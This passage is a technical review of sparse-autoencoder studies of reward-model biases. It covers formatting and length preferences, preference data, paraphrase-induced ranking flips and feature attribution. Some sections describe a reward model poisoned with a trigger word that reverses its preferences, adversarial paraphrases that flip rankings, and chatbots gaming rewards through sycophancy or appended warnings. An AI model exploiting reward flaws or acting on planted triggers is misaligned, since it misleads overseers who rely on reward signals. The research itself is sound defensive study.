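Formatting is fairly easy to isolate, because one can delete the symbols Markdown uses for headings, lists and bold text, such as # and **, and leave the words. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 1,000 prompts with Markdown answers and then strip the markup from each answer. After filtering, they kept 500 pairs of formatted and plain answers, split evenly among code, maths, reasoning and chat.

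In their example pair, the plain version is missing the words of the heading "Planning Tips", not just its symbols. They read 50 pairs and found no change in meaning, so such errors probably matter little.

For each pair, they averaged every feature's activation over the tokens and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They then ranked the features by

score = M / (V + ε)

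where M is the mean of these differences over all pairs, V is their variance, and ε is a small constant. M and V are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If two features have an M of 0.5, one with a V of 0.1 and the other with a V of 0.4, the steadier one scores about 5 and the other about 1.25. Sun and colleagues suppressed the ten features with the highest scores.

The published features respond to double asterisks, heading symbols and the separators in code comments, but their automated descriptions mostly don't mention formatting. Feature 10175, for example, fires on bold markers but is described as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts", so a developer who searched the descriptions for formatting would not find it.

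Most of the 100 top-ranked candidates lie in the first few of the model's 32 layers, mainly layers 1 to 3. Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, because the SAEs fitted poorly beyond that. The result shows where the model detects Markdown symbols, but features for more abstract qualities, such as good organisation, could lie in later layers.

### What suppression changes

RM-Bench pairs correct responses with incorrect ones in different styles. The correct response has richer formatting in Easy comparisons, the incorrect response does in Hard ones, and both have the same formatting in Normal ones. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent before and after suppression.

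| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| RewardBench 2, base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| RewardBench 2, instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |

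If the features carry a preference for formatting, suppressing them should raise Hard accuracy, lower Easy accuracy and leave Normal accuracy unchanged, which is roughly what happened. General damage to the model could explain only some of the changes in Easy and Hard accuracy. It would push all three accuracies towards 50 percent, so Normal accuracy would have fallen by much more than a point on average, and Hard accuracy would not have risen to 61 percent in URM.

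However, Sun and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, with the ten features suppressed. This also removed the reconstruction error, which an ordinary ablation keeps. If the SAE reconstructs Markdown text less faithfully than plain text, removing the error could change the preference by itself. They don't report testing for this by running the reconstruction with no features suppressed or with ten random ones suppressed.

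Suppression also removed only about 30 percent of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy. On average, Easy accuracy was 42 points higher than Hard accuracy before suppression and 29.5 points higher afterwards. RM-Bench's richer styles are longer as well as better formatted, so a preference for length may explain part of the remaining gap.

The result depends on which features are selected. With 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten selected features stayed the same, but the Hard gain in the Skywork model shrank from 9.2 points to 1.4. The four features that dropped out must have produced most of the original gain.

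Because all six reward models use the same dictionary, Sun and colleagues could also suppress the ten features they had found in Skywork in the other five models. Hard accuracy rose in all five, but overall accuracy fell in every model except URM, which was fine-tuned from the Skywork model and improved. In the Tulu 3 model, Easy accuracy dropped to 54.2 percent, below the Hard figure of 62.3, so the model now leaned towards plain text. The reward models seem to share features for Markdown but differ in how much they rely on each one.

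In two smaller tests that extend the result, suppression raised Hard accuracy from 39.1 to 44.8 percent in a reward model built on Gemma 2, and in Skywork it offset the effect of polite phrases added to wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues also claim that debiasing requires an SAE. For comparison, they averaged the activation difference between the Markdown and plain versions and subtracted this vector from every response's activations. Overall accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 percent. But this is a weak baseline, because it shifts Markdown and plain responses by the same amount. If the rest of the model were linear, the shift would not change the difference in reward between any two responses. A fairer baseline would remove each activation's component along the averaged vector.

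### Does a borrowed dictionary fit?

Llama Scope's SAEs were trained on the model before preference training changed it, so they have no feature for any new direction that training created. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had already reused an SAE in this way, applying one trained on GPT-4o's base model to its later chat versions. The SAEs in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* were trained on the reward models' own activations, but on only about 16 million tokens of HH-RLHF dialogue.

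Sun and colleagues measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the first ten layers of the Skywork model, the mean squared reconstruction error stayed below 0.0041, with 34 to 50 features active. Replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction changed the model's score by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer.

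A shift of that size could matter in a close comparison. If two responses were tied, shifting one score by 0.65 points would give the higher-scoring response a 66 percent chance of being preferred, and a shift of 1.14 points would give it a 76 percent chance. Any shift shared by both responses would cancel, but Sun and colleagues measured individual scores rather than reward gaps, so their results don't show how much would cancel. Their intervention also usually covered three to five layers.

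Above layer 9, the error, the score change and the number of active features all became much worse or erratic. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that preference training altered the upper layers most. But in their appendix, the error and the number of active features on the reward model closely match those on the base model, which casts doubt on that explanation because the base model had no preference training. Vectors in the residual stream also tend to grow longer with depth, which raises the squared error even when the share of variance explained stays the same.

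Whether a borrowed SAE is good enough also depends on the concept. Markdown is common in web text, so an SAE trained on web text will have features for it. Nagilla and colleagues also used an SAE from Llama Scope, trained on ordinary text, and it failed to separate high-reward from low-reward reasoning.

### Features of the preference data

A reward model learns its taste for formatting from somewhere, and the obvious suspect is the people who labelled the data. Movva, Milli and colleagues trained SAEs on the preference pairs themselves in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which they posted in October 2025 and presented at ICLR, a large AI conference, in 2026. Their method doesn't use a reward model's activations at all:

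1. Turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers with one of OpenAI's embedding models, which give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Subtract one response's list from the other's.
2. Train an SAE on these differences, with 32 features and about four active per pair. A positive strength means that response A shows more of the trait, and a negative one means that response B does.
3. Show GPT-5 five pairs on which a feature is strong and ask what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs. Keep the feature if its judgements correlate significantly with the feature's strengths.
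4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the feature's strength z and the difference in word count ℓ:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

The coefficient β describes how the feature relates to preference among pairs with the same difference in length. It doesn't establish that annotators chose a response because of the feature.

The dictionary is much smaller than those for reward models, but larger ones mostly added near-duplicates and did not predict the labels better. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed the test in step 3, compared with 4.9 when principal component analysis replaced the SAE. The descriptions still match the features only loosely, with an average correlation of 0.33 between the smaller model's judgements and the features' strengths.

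Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. LMArena contains votes from a public website where users compare chatbots. Community Alignment and PRISM contain conversations about values, and the Reddit data rank comments by upvotes. The others are HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train Tulu 3, an open chatbot. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right.

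They trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset and compared its predictions with the features' predictions to see how much of the labels the features explain. They used AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a pair won by response A above a pair won by response B. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column divides the features' gain over guessing by the reward model's gain over guessing.

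| Dataset | Reward model | SAE features | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share of 67 percent measures how well the features predict human labels, not how much of a reward model's score they explain. The low figure for HH-RLHF matters most because the model Riggs and Brinkmann studied was trained on that dataset. Most of the loss there occurs before the SAE, since a classifier on the full embeddings gets only about half of the reward model's gain. The embeddings cover the responses but not the prompt, and Movva and colleagues found that adding prompt-response interaction terms helped on HH-RLHF.

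The features show how much annotators' tastes vary. The numbers below show how a response's chance of beating its rival changes when it has more of a given trait than the rival rather than less, with the difference in length held constant.

| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
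| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Short, minimal response | −34 |

The labels in at least some datasets favor Markdown, though Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of the annotators for one of these datasets, Community Alignment, preferred paragraphs to lists.

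The datasets differ most on safety. LMArena's voters usually preferred a response that complied to one that refused, often when the request was for sexual or otherwise toxic content. A reward model with 3 billion parameters trained on these votes scored 8.9 percent on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25 percent. Movva and colleagues then swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. The safety score rose to 46.2 percent, with no clear change in the other sections. Shi and colleagues gained only one or two points by removing pairs, but their datasets already mostly rewarded safe answers.

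### Comparing the data with the reward model

Nobody has yet matched features of the preference data with features of a reward model trained on the same data. One could do this by rerunning the regression above with the reward model's choice in place of the human label, then comparing the two values of β for each trait. If they agree, the model has learned the preference the annotators expressed. If the trait affects only the labels, the model has failed to learn that preference. An effect found only in the model's choices must come from elsewhere, such as pretraining or overgeneralisation.

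The "I don't know" feature gives a rough idea of what such a comparison might show. On HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers the win rate by 14 points, so a response that does this more than an otherwise equal one wins about 43 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a penalty of 0.28 reward points. This is close to the 0.33 points from nostalgebraist's string counts and well below the 1.23 points in Riggs's example, so the reward model may have amplified a mild preference in the data.

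Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model might also learn to penalise a topic even where it is relevant. Annotators of Community Alignment disliked responses that mention environmental sustainability, by 34 points. The examples suggest this was because the topic was irrelevant, as when someone asked for formal outfits and got advice about renting clothes. An SAE on the reward model could show whether a sustainability feature also lowers the scores of answers to questions about the environment.

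### Length

Length is harder to study than formatting because researchers can't produce pairs of responses that differ only in length. Shortening a response also removes detail, and may remove the conclusion and closing punctuation.

Length is also a property of the whole response, not of any one token. Suppose a feature for full stops fires at a strength of 2 on every twentieth token. Its average activation is 0.1 in responses of both 100 and 400 tokens, but its total rises from 10 to 40. Such a feature therefore shows no relation to length when activations are averaged, as in SteerRM, whereas almost every feature looks like a length feature when they are summed.

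Holding the word count constant doesn't fully solve this. After controlling for length in the Reddit data, Movva and colleagues found that "concise, direct advice" raises the win rate by 31 points and a "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" raises it by 29. Those features presumably capture some aspect of content that usually goes with being short or long, but it isn't clear from their descriptions which aspect.

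In the reasoning study by Nagilla and colleagues, high-reward solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, and low-reward ones 453. Such a difference in length can make features look like signs of good reasoning. Two of the features that best distinguished the groups were feature 15968, which fired on symbolic maths, such as "matrix" and "theta", and feature 4205, which fired on words like "formula", "remember" and "must". A longer solution has room for more of both kinds of language, and one that breaks off early may contain neither.

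All of the high-reward solutions closed their reasoning section, compared with 83 percent of the low-reward ones. Ranking the solutions by length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer together was correct 70 percent of the time. Ranking them by length alone was correct only 60 percent of the time, which is surprisingly low given the median lengths. This suggests that a fair number of low-reward solutions were very long, perhaps because they rambled without reaching an answer.

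Completeness doesn't explain everything, though, because their word-frequency classifier did just as well after they deleted digits and phrases such as "final answer" from the texts. The groups' wording must also differ in some other way. A stricter check would keep only finished solutions of similar length and test whether any features still differed between the groups. Even then, the activations came from a policy, not a reward model, so they could show what a policy represents when it reads a rewarded solution, but not what raises a score.

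Researchers can detect length in reward models without an SAE. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on final-layer activations to detect simple biases, including length, and the best classifiers were almost perfect. After they removed the length direction from the activations, the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt was 0.09 or less in all five reward models.

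SAE features do less well at this. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the difference between the final-layer vectors of chosen and rejected responses, then looked for the feature that best tracked each of several traits, including length, formatting and confidence. The correlation between these features and their traits averaged only 0.26. It rose to 0.55 when they assigned one feature to each trait in advance and trained it on measured differences, such as word counts, and on responses rewritten to be longer or shorter.

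Even with these better features, it mattered how they edited the value head. For a direction v, the edited weights are

w′ = w − λ (w·v / v·v) v

With λ = 1, the head no longer responds to v. Accuracy on three tests of style bias rose by about half a point when v was the feature's decoder direction, and by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points when v was the direction in which the whole activation tends to move as the feature gets stronger. A likely reason is that longer responses differ from shorter ones in many ways, so the score can still depend on the other differences after the head stops responding to one length feature. The broader direction includes those differences, but it may also include useful detail and completeness.

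Whether a developer should remove a preference for length therefore depends on what the extra words contain. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, once with a reward model and once with the same reward model edited for several traits. The average response grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, rated the shorter responses slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. With a Llama chatbot, the edit also shortened the responses and left the ratings about the same. Most of the extra length in these two cases was padding.

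*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that an edit for length alone may redirect training towards another bias. Among 14,375 chatbot replies to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, those with one of two kinds of sycophancy were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A reward model that no longer favours long answers might give those replies a relative advantage. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, sycophancy fell along with length, but they used a separate edit for sycophancy.

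## 2026: Features that change when only the wording changes

For *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026), Shunchang Liu, Xin Chen, Belén Martín-Urcelay and Francesco Croce took response pairs that a reward model ranked correctly, changed the wording until the ranking flipped, and looked for the features that changed when the ranking did. They started from the model's mistakes, while the studies of formatting and length start from a trait that researchers already suspect.

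### Unstable preferences and unstable features

A change of wording preserves meaning, in their definition, if both responses keep their content and people would still prefer the same one. A reward model shows preference instability on a pair if such a change reverses its ranking:

r(chosen) > r(rejected), but r(changed chosen) < r(changed rejected)

To define an unstable feature, they average each feature's strength over the tokens of a response and take the absolute difference between the two responses:

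d_i = |f_i(chosen) − f_i(rejected)|

Feature i is unstable if the average of d_i over many pairs moves by more than a set threshold when the wording changes.

Like the contrastive score, this measure doesn't include the reward, so a feature can be unstable without affecting the reward. The measure can also miss an important feature. Suppose a feature averages 3 on the chosen response and 0 on the rejected one, and rewording swaps the two values. Its preference signal has reversed, but d_i is 3 both times, so the feature counts as stable.

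### Three kinds of change

The researchers changed the pairs in three ways. First, a language model paraphrased both responses, focusing on the words the score was most sensitive to, until the ranking flipped or the process reached a limit. Second, they added a short warning to the better response and a short endorsement to the worse one. Third, they added a meaningless trigger word to the prompt. This change applies only to a model whose training data someone has tampered with so that the word reverses its preferences.

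They tested four reward models:

- Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama below) and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B (Skywork-Qwen), two strong recent models
- Beaver-7B, trained for safety
- Poisoned-Reward-7B, trained on data in which 10 percent of the examples were poisoned to plant the trigger

Most of the pairs came from the harmlessness test set of HH-RLHF. Skywork-Llama initially ranked 61.9 percent of those 2,312 pairs correctly. Paraphrasing flipped 41 percent of the correct rankings, and added phrases flipped 36 percent. In the poisoned model, the trigger flipped 92.5 percent.

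The second dataset, built from TruthfulQA, is harder to interpret. Skywork-Llama ranked 28.4 percent of the dataset's pairs correctly before any change, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the experiments on this dataset cover an unusual minority of pairs.

The changes may also alter meaning. Ending a response with a warning that it may be harmful gives the reader new information about it, and a reader might reasonably rate it lower. The paraphrases can also change the tone. In the paper's example, a serious reply about drinking becomes one that opens with "Wow". The paper reports no test in which people ranked the changed pairs.

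### Detecting the changed pairs

In *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained gated SAEs with 16,384 features for each reward model, using text only from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They used the layer 12 SAE for the main experiments.

They then trained a small neural network to tell flipped pairs from the original ones, using the differences d_i for all the features as input. For comparison, they trained the same network on the layer's raw activations, also averaged over tokens and subtracted. The table gives accuracy on HH-RLHF in percent, where guessing would get about 50.

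| Reward model | Change | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Paraphrase | 50.9 | 94.6 |
| Skywork-Llama | Added phrases | 68.9 | 93.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen | Paraphrase | 56.1 | 94.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen | Added phrases | 77.5 | 94.9 |
| Beaver | Paraphrase | 54.1 | 92.1 |
| Beaver | Added phrases | 78.8 | 95.5 |
| Poisoned | Paraphrase | 51.4 | 92.7 |
| Poisoned | Added phrases | 73.6 | 98.2 |
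| Poisoned | Trigger | 54.3 | 92.7 |

The features clearly help this network, but it may have learned to detect rewording rather than unstable rankings, because all the unflipped pairs in the data were originals. Distinguishing the two would require reworded pairs whose ranking stayed the same. The failed attempts to flip a ranking (59 percent of the total for Skywork-Llama) could have provided them.

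The network partly learned the habits of GPT-4o, which wrote the training paraphrases. When Liu and colleagues had Claude write new ones for Skywork-Llama, the network's accuracy fell from 94.6 to 72.5 percent. The AUC fell less, from 98.8 to 89.6 percent, so the network still ranked most changed pairs above original ones, but its threshold for separating them was wrong. Accuracy also fell, from 93.9 to 83.1 percent, on added phrases that the network had not seen in training.

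### Why features beat the activations they come from

An SAE computes its features from the activations, so at any one token the features cannot contain information the activations lack. A rise from 50.9 to 94.6 percent therefore needs an explanation.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to disentanglement, meaning that the SAE separates stable and unstable signals that are mixed in the raw activations. To rule out simpler explanations, they tried two more detectors on the poisoned model: a linear classifier on the raw activations and their original network on the activations' principal components. On paraphrases, the linear classifier reached 49.2 percent and the network reached 48.6 percent. They conclude that the gain is specific to the sparse features.

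However, neither of these baselines changes when the averaging happens. The raw detector receives the average of the token vectors. The SAE first encodes each token, setting weak signals to zero, and its detector receives the average of the encodings. Because the encoding is nonlinear, that average can't be calculated from the average of the token vectors, so the SAE detector receives information that averaging has removed from the raw detector's input.

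In an invented example, a feature's encoder takes the dot product of the activation with a direction, subtracts 2, and sets negative results to zero. The dot products are 4, 0, 0 and 0 over the four tokens of one response, and 1 at each of the four tokens of another. Both average 1, so the raw detector can't distinguish the responses along this direction, but the feature's average strength is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

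The earliest version of *Preference Instability in Reward Models* did not make clear whether the SAE encoded each token or the average of the tokens. The later version states that the SAE encodes each token before averaging, and the explanation depends on this order.

Subtracting the two responses may remove even more information from the raw detector's input. If a change adds the same vector v to both averages, v cancels, because (a + v) − (b + v) = a − b. Feature strengths need not cancel, since adding v can lift a feature above its threshold in one response and leave it at zero in the other. This would fit the HH-RLHF results. Raw activations did worst on paraphrases, where one language model rewrote both responses, and on the trigger, which both responses share. They did better on added phrases, which differ between the two. On TruthfulQA, where answers are often a sentence or less and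 averaging loses less detail, they reached 68.1 percent on paraphrases for Skywork-Llama and 88.7 percent on the trigger.

This explanation is inferred from how the inputs are computed, and no source tests it on reward models. But earlier work on ordinary language models shows that how tokens are pooled can matter a lot. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues sorted prompts into harmful and harmless. Features beat raw activations on all their synthetic datasets only when the researchers took each feature's maximum over the whole prompt. With prompts written by people, using just the last token worked better.

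Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, suspected that such comparisons put raw activations at a disadvantage, because taking the maximum of each entry works poorly for raw vectors. On 60 datasets, classifiers on pooled features beat the best last-token classifier on raw activations 19.6 percent of the time. That fell to 8.7 percent when the researchers added a raw-activation classifier that learns which tokens to weight most and allowed either pooled or last-token versions for both features and raw activations.

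That learned weighting would also be a natural baseline for the reward models. Another would be an untrained encoder of the same width, applied to each token before averaging. If the untrained encoder also detected paraphrases well, the advantage would come from encoding each token before averaging rather than from the learned dictionary.

One of the added baselines, the network on principal components, also scored suspiciously low, detecting the trigger with 34.5 percent accuracy. Random guessing would almost never do that badly on about 950 test examples, the number implied by the reported percentages. The random split into training and test data may be the cause. If an original pair is in one part and its changed twin is in the other, a classifier that barely distinguishes them will give the test example its twin's label, which is always wrong. The paper doesn't say whether twins were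 kept together. If they weren't, the raw detectors' accuracy understates what the activations contain.

### Suppressing features or correcting the score

Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the flips in two ways, neither of which retrains the reward model.

The first suppresses features. They ranked all features by how much their average strength rose when the wording changed, over chosen and rejected responses together, and kept the top 200. While the reward model scores a response, the method replaces the layer-12 activation with

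x̂ + Σ (η − 1) f_i d_i

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, d_i is now the decoder direction, as in earlier sections, and the sum runs over the 200 features. Since x̂ already contains f_i d_i, this leaves η f_i d_i of each feature. The main results use η = −0.001, which is ablation in all but name.

The second method leaves the activations alone and adds a learned correction to the score:

corrected score = r + v·LayerNorm(f) + b

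Here f is the list of all 16,384 average strengths, LayerNorm rescales the list, and v and b are learned. For each changed pair, training pushes the better response's corrected score at least 1 point above the worse response's. It also penalises any correction to the original pairs.

The test pairs include only those that the reward model ranked correctly before the rewording and incorrectly after it, so its accuracy without correction is 100 percent on the original pairs and 0 percent on the reworded ones. The table shows how each method changes these figures on HH-RLHF.

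| Reward model | Change | Flips undone, suppression | Flips undone, correction | Originals still right, suppression | Originals still right, correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Paraphrase | 29.5 | 20.5 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Skywork-Llama | Added phrases | 25.2 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 96.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen | Paraphrase | 44.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 | 93.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen | Added phrases | 60.5 | 95.2 | 74.8 | 93.9 |
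| Beaver | Paraphrase | 25.5 | 65.3 | 92.3 | 85.2 |
| Beaver | Added phrases | 39.3 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 86.8 |
| Poisoned | Paraphrase | 35.4 | 26.6 | 84.8 | 98.1 |
| Poisoned | Added phrases | 50.4 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 95.6 |
| Poisoned | Trigger | 95.1 | 21.3 | 95.6 | 97.7 |

Both methods mostly beat a simpler one, which subtracts the average activation difference between changed and original text. On Skywork-Llama, the simpler method undid 8.0 percent of the flips caused by paraphrases and 10.3 percent of those caused by added phrases.

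The learned correction scores best on added phrases, but the test always puts the warning on the better response and the endorsement on the worse one. The correction can therefore learn to add points for warnings and subtract them for endorsements, without judging the responses at all. A bad answer with a warning attached would then gain points too, and a chatbot trained on the corrected score might learn to end its answers with warnings. Liu and colleagues also tested phrases absent from the correction's training data, and it still undid 68.7 percent of the flips on Skywork-Llama. But the new warnings were again on the better responses. Testing with warnings on the worse responses would show whether the correction relies on this shortcut.

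The trigger provides no such clue, because it is in the prompt that both responses share. If the trigger strengthens a feature equally in both responses, the correction changes both scores by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. This probably explains why the correction undid only 21.3 percent of these flips, while suppression, which acts before the later layers can use the trigger's signal, undid 95.1 percent. On TruthfulQA, however, the correction undid 91.5 percent. The better answers in that test come from the dataset and the worse ones from two Llama models, so the correction could learn to tell them apart by their origin.

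### What suppression costs

Suppression also made the two Skywork models worse at ordinary judgements. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench 2 before and after suppressing the 200 features chosen for paraphrases in HH-RLHF. The overall figures match an average over prompts rather than over the six domains, so they aren't comparable with the overall scores given for SARM.

| Domain | Skywork-Qwen | Skywork-Llama |
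|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 76.6 → 53.3 | 80.8 → 74.3 |
| Precise instructions | 45.0 → 29.4 | 61.2 → 40.0 |
| Maths | 73.2 → 37.2 | 76.5 → 71.0 |
| Safety | 92.0 → 93.1 | 95.1 → 95.8 |
| Focus | 96.4 → 59.4 | 98.0 → 92.9 |
| Ties | 84.3 → 30.4 | 86.3 → 78.4 |
| Overall | 83.0 → 59.6 | 87.0 → 81.4 |

Like the format suppression in *SteerRM*, this method runs the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction, so the loss may come from reconstruction error rather than the 200 missing features. Liu and colleagues give no reconstruction figures, but two patterns in their results suggest that reconstruction error is the cause.

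Both models kept their accuracy on safety but became less accurate in every other domain. The SAEs had trained only on dialogues about harmlessness, so training put little pressure on them to learn directions for maths or for following precise instructions.

The loss in score also hardly depended on which features were suppressed, even though each of the four combinations of wording change and dataset had its own set. Skywork-Qwen scored between 57.9 and 59.8 across the four sets, and Skywork-Llama between 80.4 and 81.4. Unless the sets largely overlap, the features themselves can't easily explain such similar scores. The learned correction, which never feeds the reconstruction into the model, left Skywork-Qwen at 83.0 in the paraphrase setting.

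Like *SteerRM*, the paper doesn't report a run with nothing suppressed. The closest control suppresses 200 random features instead of the selected ones, with the same SAE and η. Liu and colleagues ran it only on the poisoned model, where suppressing either set gave a RewardBench 2 score of 41.4, compared with 41.8 without any intervention. Because the score barely fell there, the control can't show what caused the large drop in Skywork-Qwen.

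A good reconstruction score would not have been enough to rule out a fault in the SAE either. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an older model of the same family, explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall but left 33 percent of the variance outside one dominant direction unexplained.

### Do a few features drive the flips?

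The random control is more informative about the flips themselves. If a small set of features drives them, suppressing that set should undo far more flips than suppressing 200 others. These are the results for the poisoned model on HH-RLHF:

| Change | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added phrases | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The claim is well supported for the trigger, where about 1 percent of the dictionary's features account for nearly all the reversals and random features have little effect. It is partly supported for added phrases. It fails for paraphrases, because the difference between 35.4 and 34.8 percent is a single test pair.

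Random suppression can undo a third of the paraphrase flips, probably because many of them left the two responses with nearly equal scores. The paraphrasing stopped as soon as the changed chosen response no longer scored higher, and almost any disturbance of the activations will reverse some of these flips. This effect may explain most of the 29.5 percent for Skywork-Llama, but no random control exists for that model.

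Liu and colleagues attribute the weak result to paraphrases shifting features that also carry legitimate content. The flips may instead come from small changes in thousands of features, or from parts of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture. The selection also includes only features that get stronger, so if a paraphrase flips a pair by weakening something that raised the better response's score, there is no strengthened feature to suppress.

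The abstract of *Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the instability to unstable features in the full paper, but the version on the website of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, presents this as a hypothesis. For paraphrases, the more cautious wording fits the evidence better. In the poisoned model, SAE features identified paraphrased pairs with 92.7 percent accuracy, but suppressing the 200 features whose activations rose most did no more to restore the rankings than suppressing 200 random ones.

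## 2025–2026: How much of the score the features account for

The failure on paraphrases may mean either that the change in score is spread over thousands of features or that it lies in the part of the activation that the SAE leaves out. Riggs and Brinkmann faced the same ambiguity when their ablations closed only part of the reward gap between two responses. To resolve it, researchers need to know what share of the gap the SAE's features account for. In SARM, the features account for 100 percent by construction, but only for SARM's own scores.

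### Ranking features by reward alignment

In April 2026, Nadaf proposed a low-compute way to look for the features that matter in an existing reward model. The reward-lens library trains a TopK SAE on one layer and ranks its features by reward alignment, w·d_i. Nadaf estimates that training takes 8 to 24 hours per layer on one A100 GPU, while the ranking takes almost no time.

Nadaf asks whether a few features have large alignments while the rest are close to zero, and whether the top features, far fewer than the whole dictionary, account for most of the variation in reward. If both were true, a person could learn most of what the reward model scores highly from a short list of features. Nadaf had not run this analysis and called it the next high-priority experiment. The appendix's claim that the full feature set leaves only "a small fraction" of the reward variance unexplained remains a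 guess until someone runs the decomposition.

### Contribution and effect in two reward models

Nadaf tested whether contributions to the score predict causal effects, using the reward models' own components instead of SAE features. The models were Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, which predicts 19 ratings and combines them. Each model has 64 components, an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer in each of its 32 layers.

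A component's contribution is the dot product of w with its output at the last token. Nadaf measured each component's effect by activation patching, which meant running the model on the preferred response, swapping in the component's output from the rejected response, and recording how much the score changed. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the sizes of the contributions and the sizes of the effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

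| Preference pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, so each model's mean covers three pairs. Nadaf acknowledges this limitation and treats the individual numbers as rough.

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but swapping them had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP had the largest effect, at 30.31 points. Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths compensate if a late component fails, but later layers cannot replace what the early ones supply.

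Redundancy can't explain the largest mismatch, though. Only the normalisation step and the value head come after the MLP in layer 31, and neither could compensate for a change in its output. So swapping that output at the last token must change the score by roughly the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two responses.

The near-zero effect could instead come from how the library handles texts of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and stops where the shorter text ends. If the rejected response was shorter, the last token of the preferred response kept its own activation. The swap then could not change the score, because the last MLP's output at any other token never reaches the value head. Alternatively, the 5.60 points may be the MLP's contribution to one response, in which case it could add about as much to the other and the swap would change little.

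The large effects in early layers may also be partly an artifact of the swap. The first MLP's output depends heavily on the word at each position, and the two responses have different words at the same position. Swapping that output throughout the response therefore mixes two texts, which would disturb almost any score. The swap changes the score by 30 points, nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 points on Skywork's helpfulness pairs.

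For ArmoRM, the contributions are approximate because Nadaf uses the average of the 19 rating directions as w, while the model weights the ratings differently for each prompt.

The correlations are therefore weak evidence of how much a component's contribution differs from its effect in reward models, although the two can still differ for any component before the last.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the SAE case. Nadaf extracted directions for six traits from contrasting responses, added them to Skywork's residual stream in varying amounts, and measured the change in score. The agreement direction had a cosine similarity of 0.340 with w and raised the score by 1.00 per unit. The hedging direction had a similarity of 0.245 and raised the score by 0.71 per unit. The six traits ranked in the same order on both measures, and the ratio of effect to similarity was between 2.8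 and 3.0 for all of them.

Reward alignment predicted effect very well here. But if the directions enter at the end of the model, the formula for the score requires a constant ratio, and researchers have trained most dictionaries for reward models on earlier layers. To check whether alignment also predicts effect in those layers, one could ablate a few hundred features one at a time and compare each change in score with the predicted −f_i (w·d_i).

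### Why a good reconstruction can lose the score

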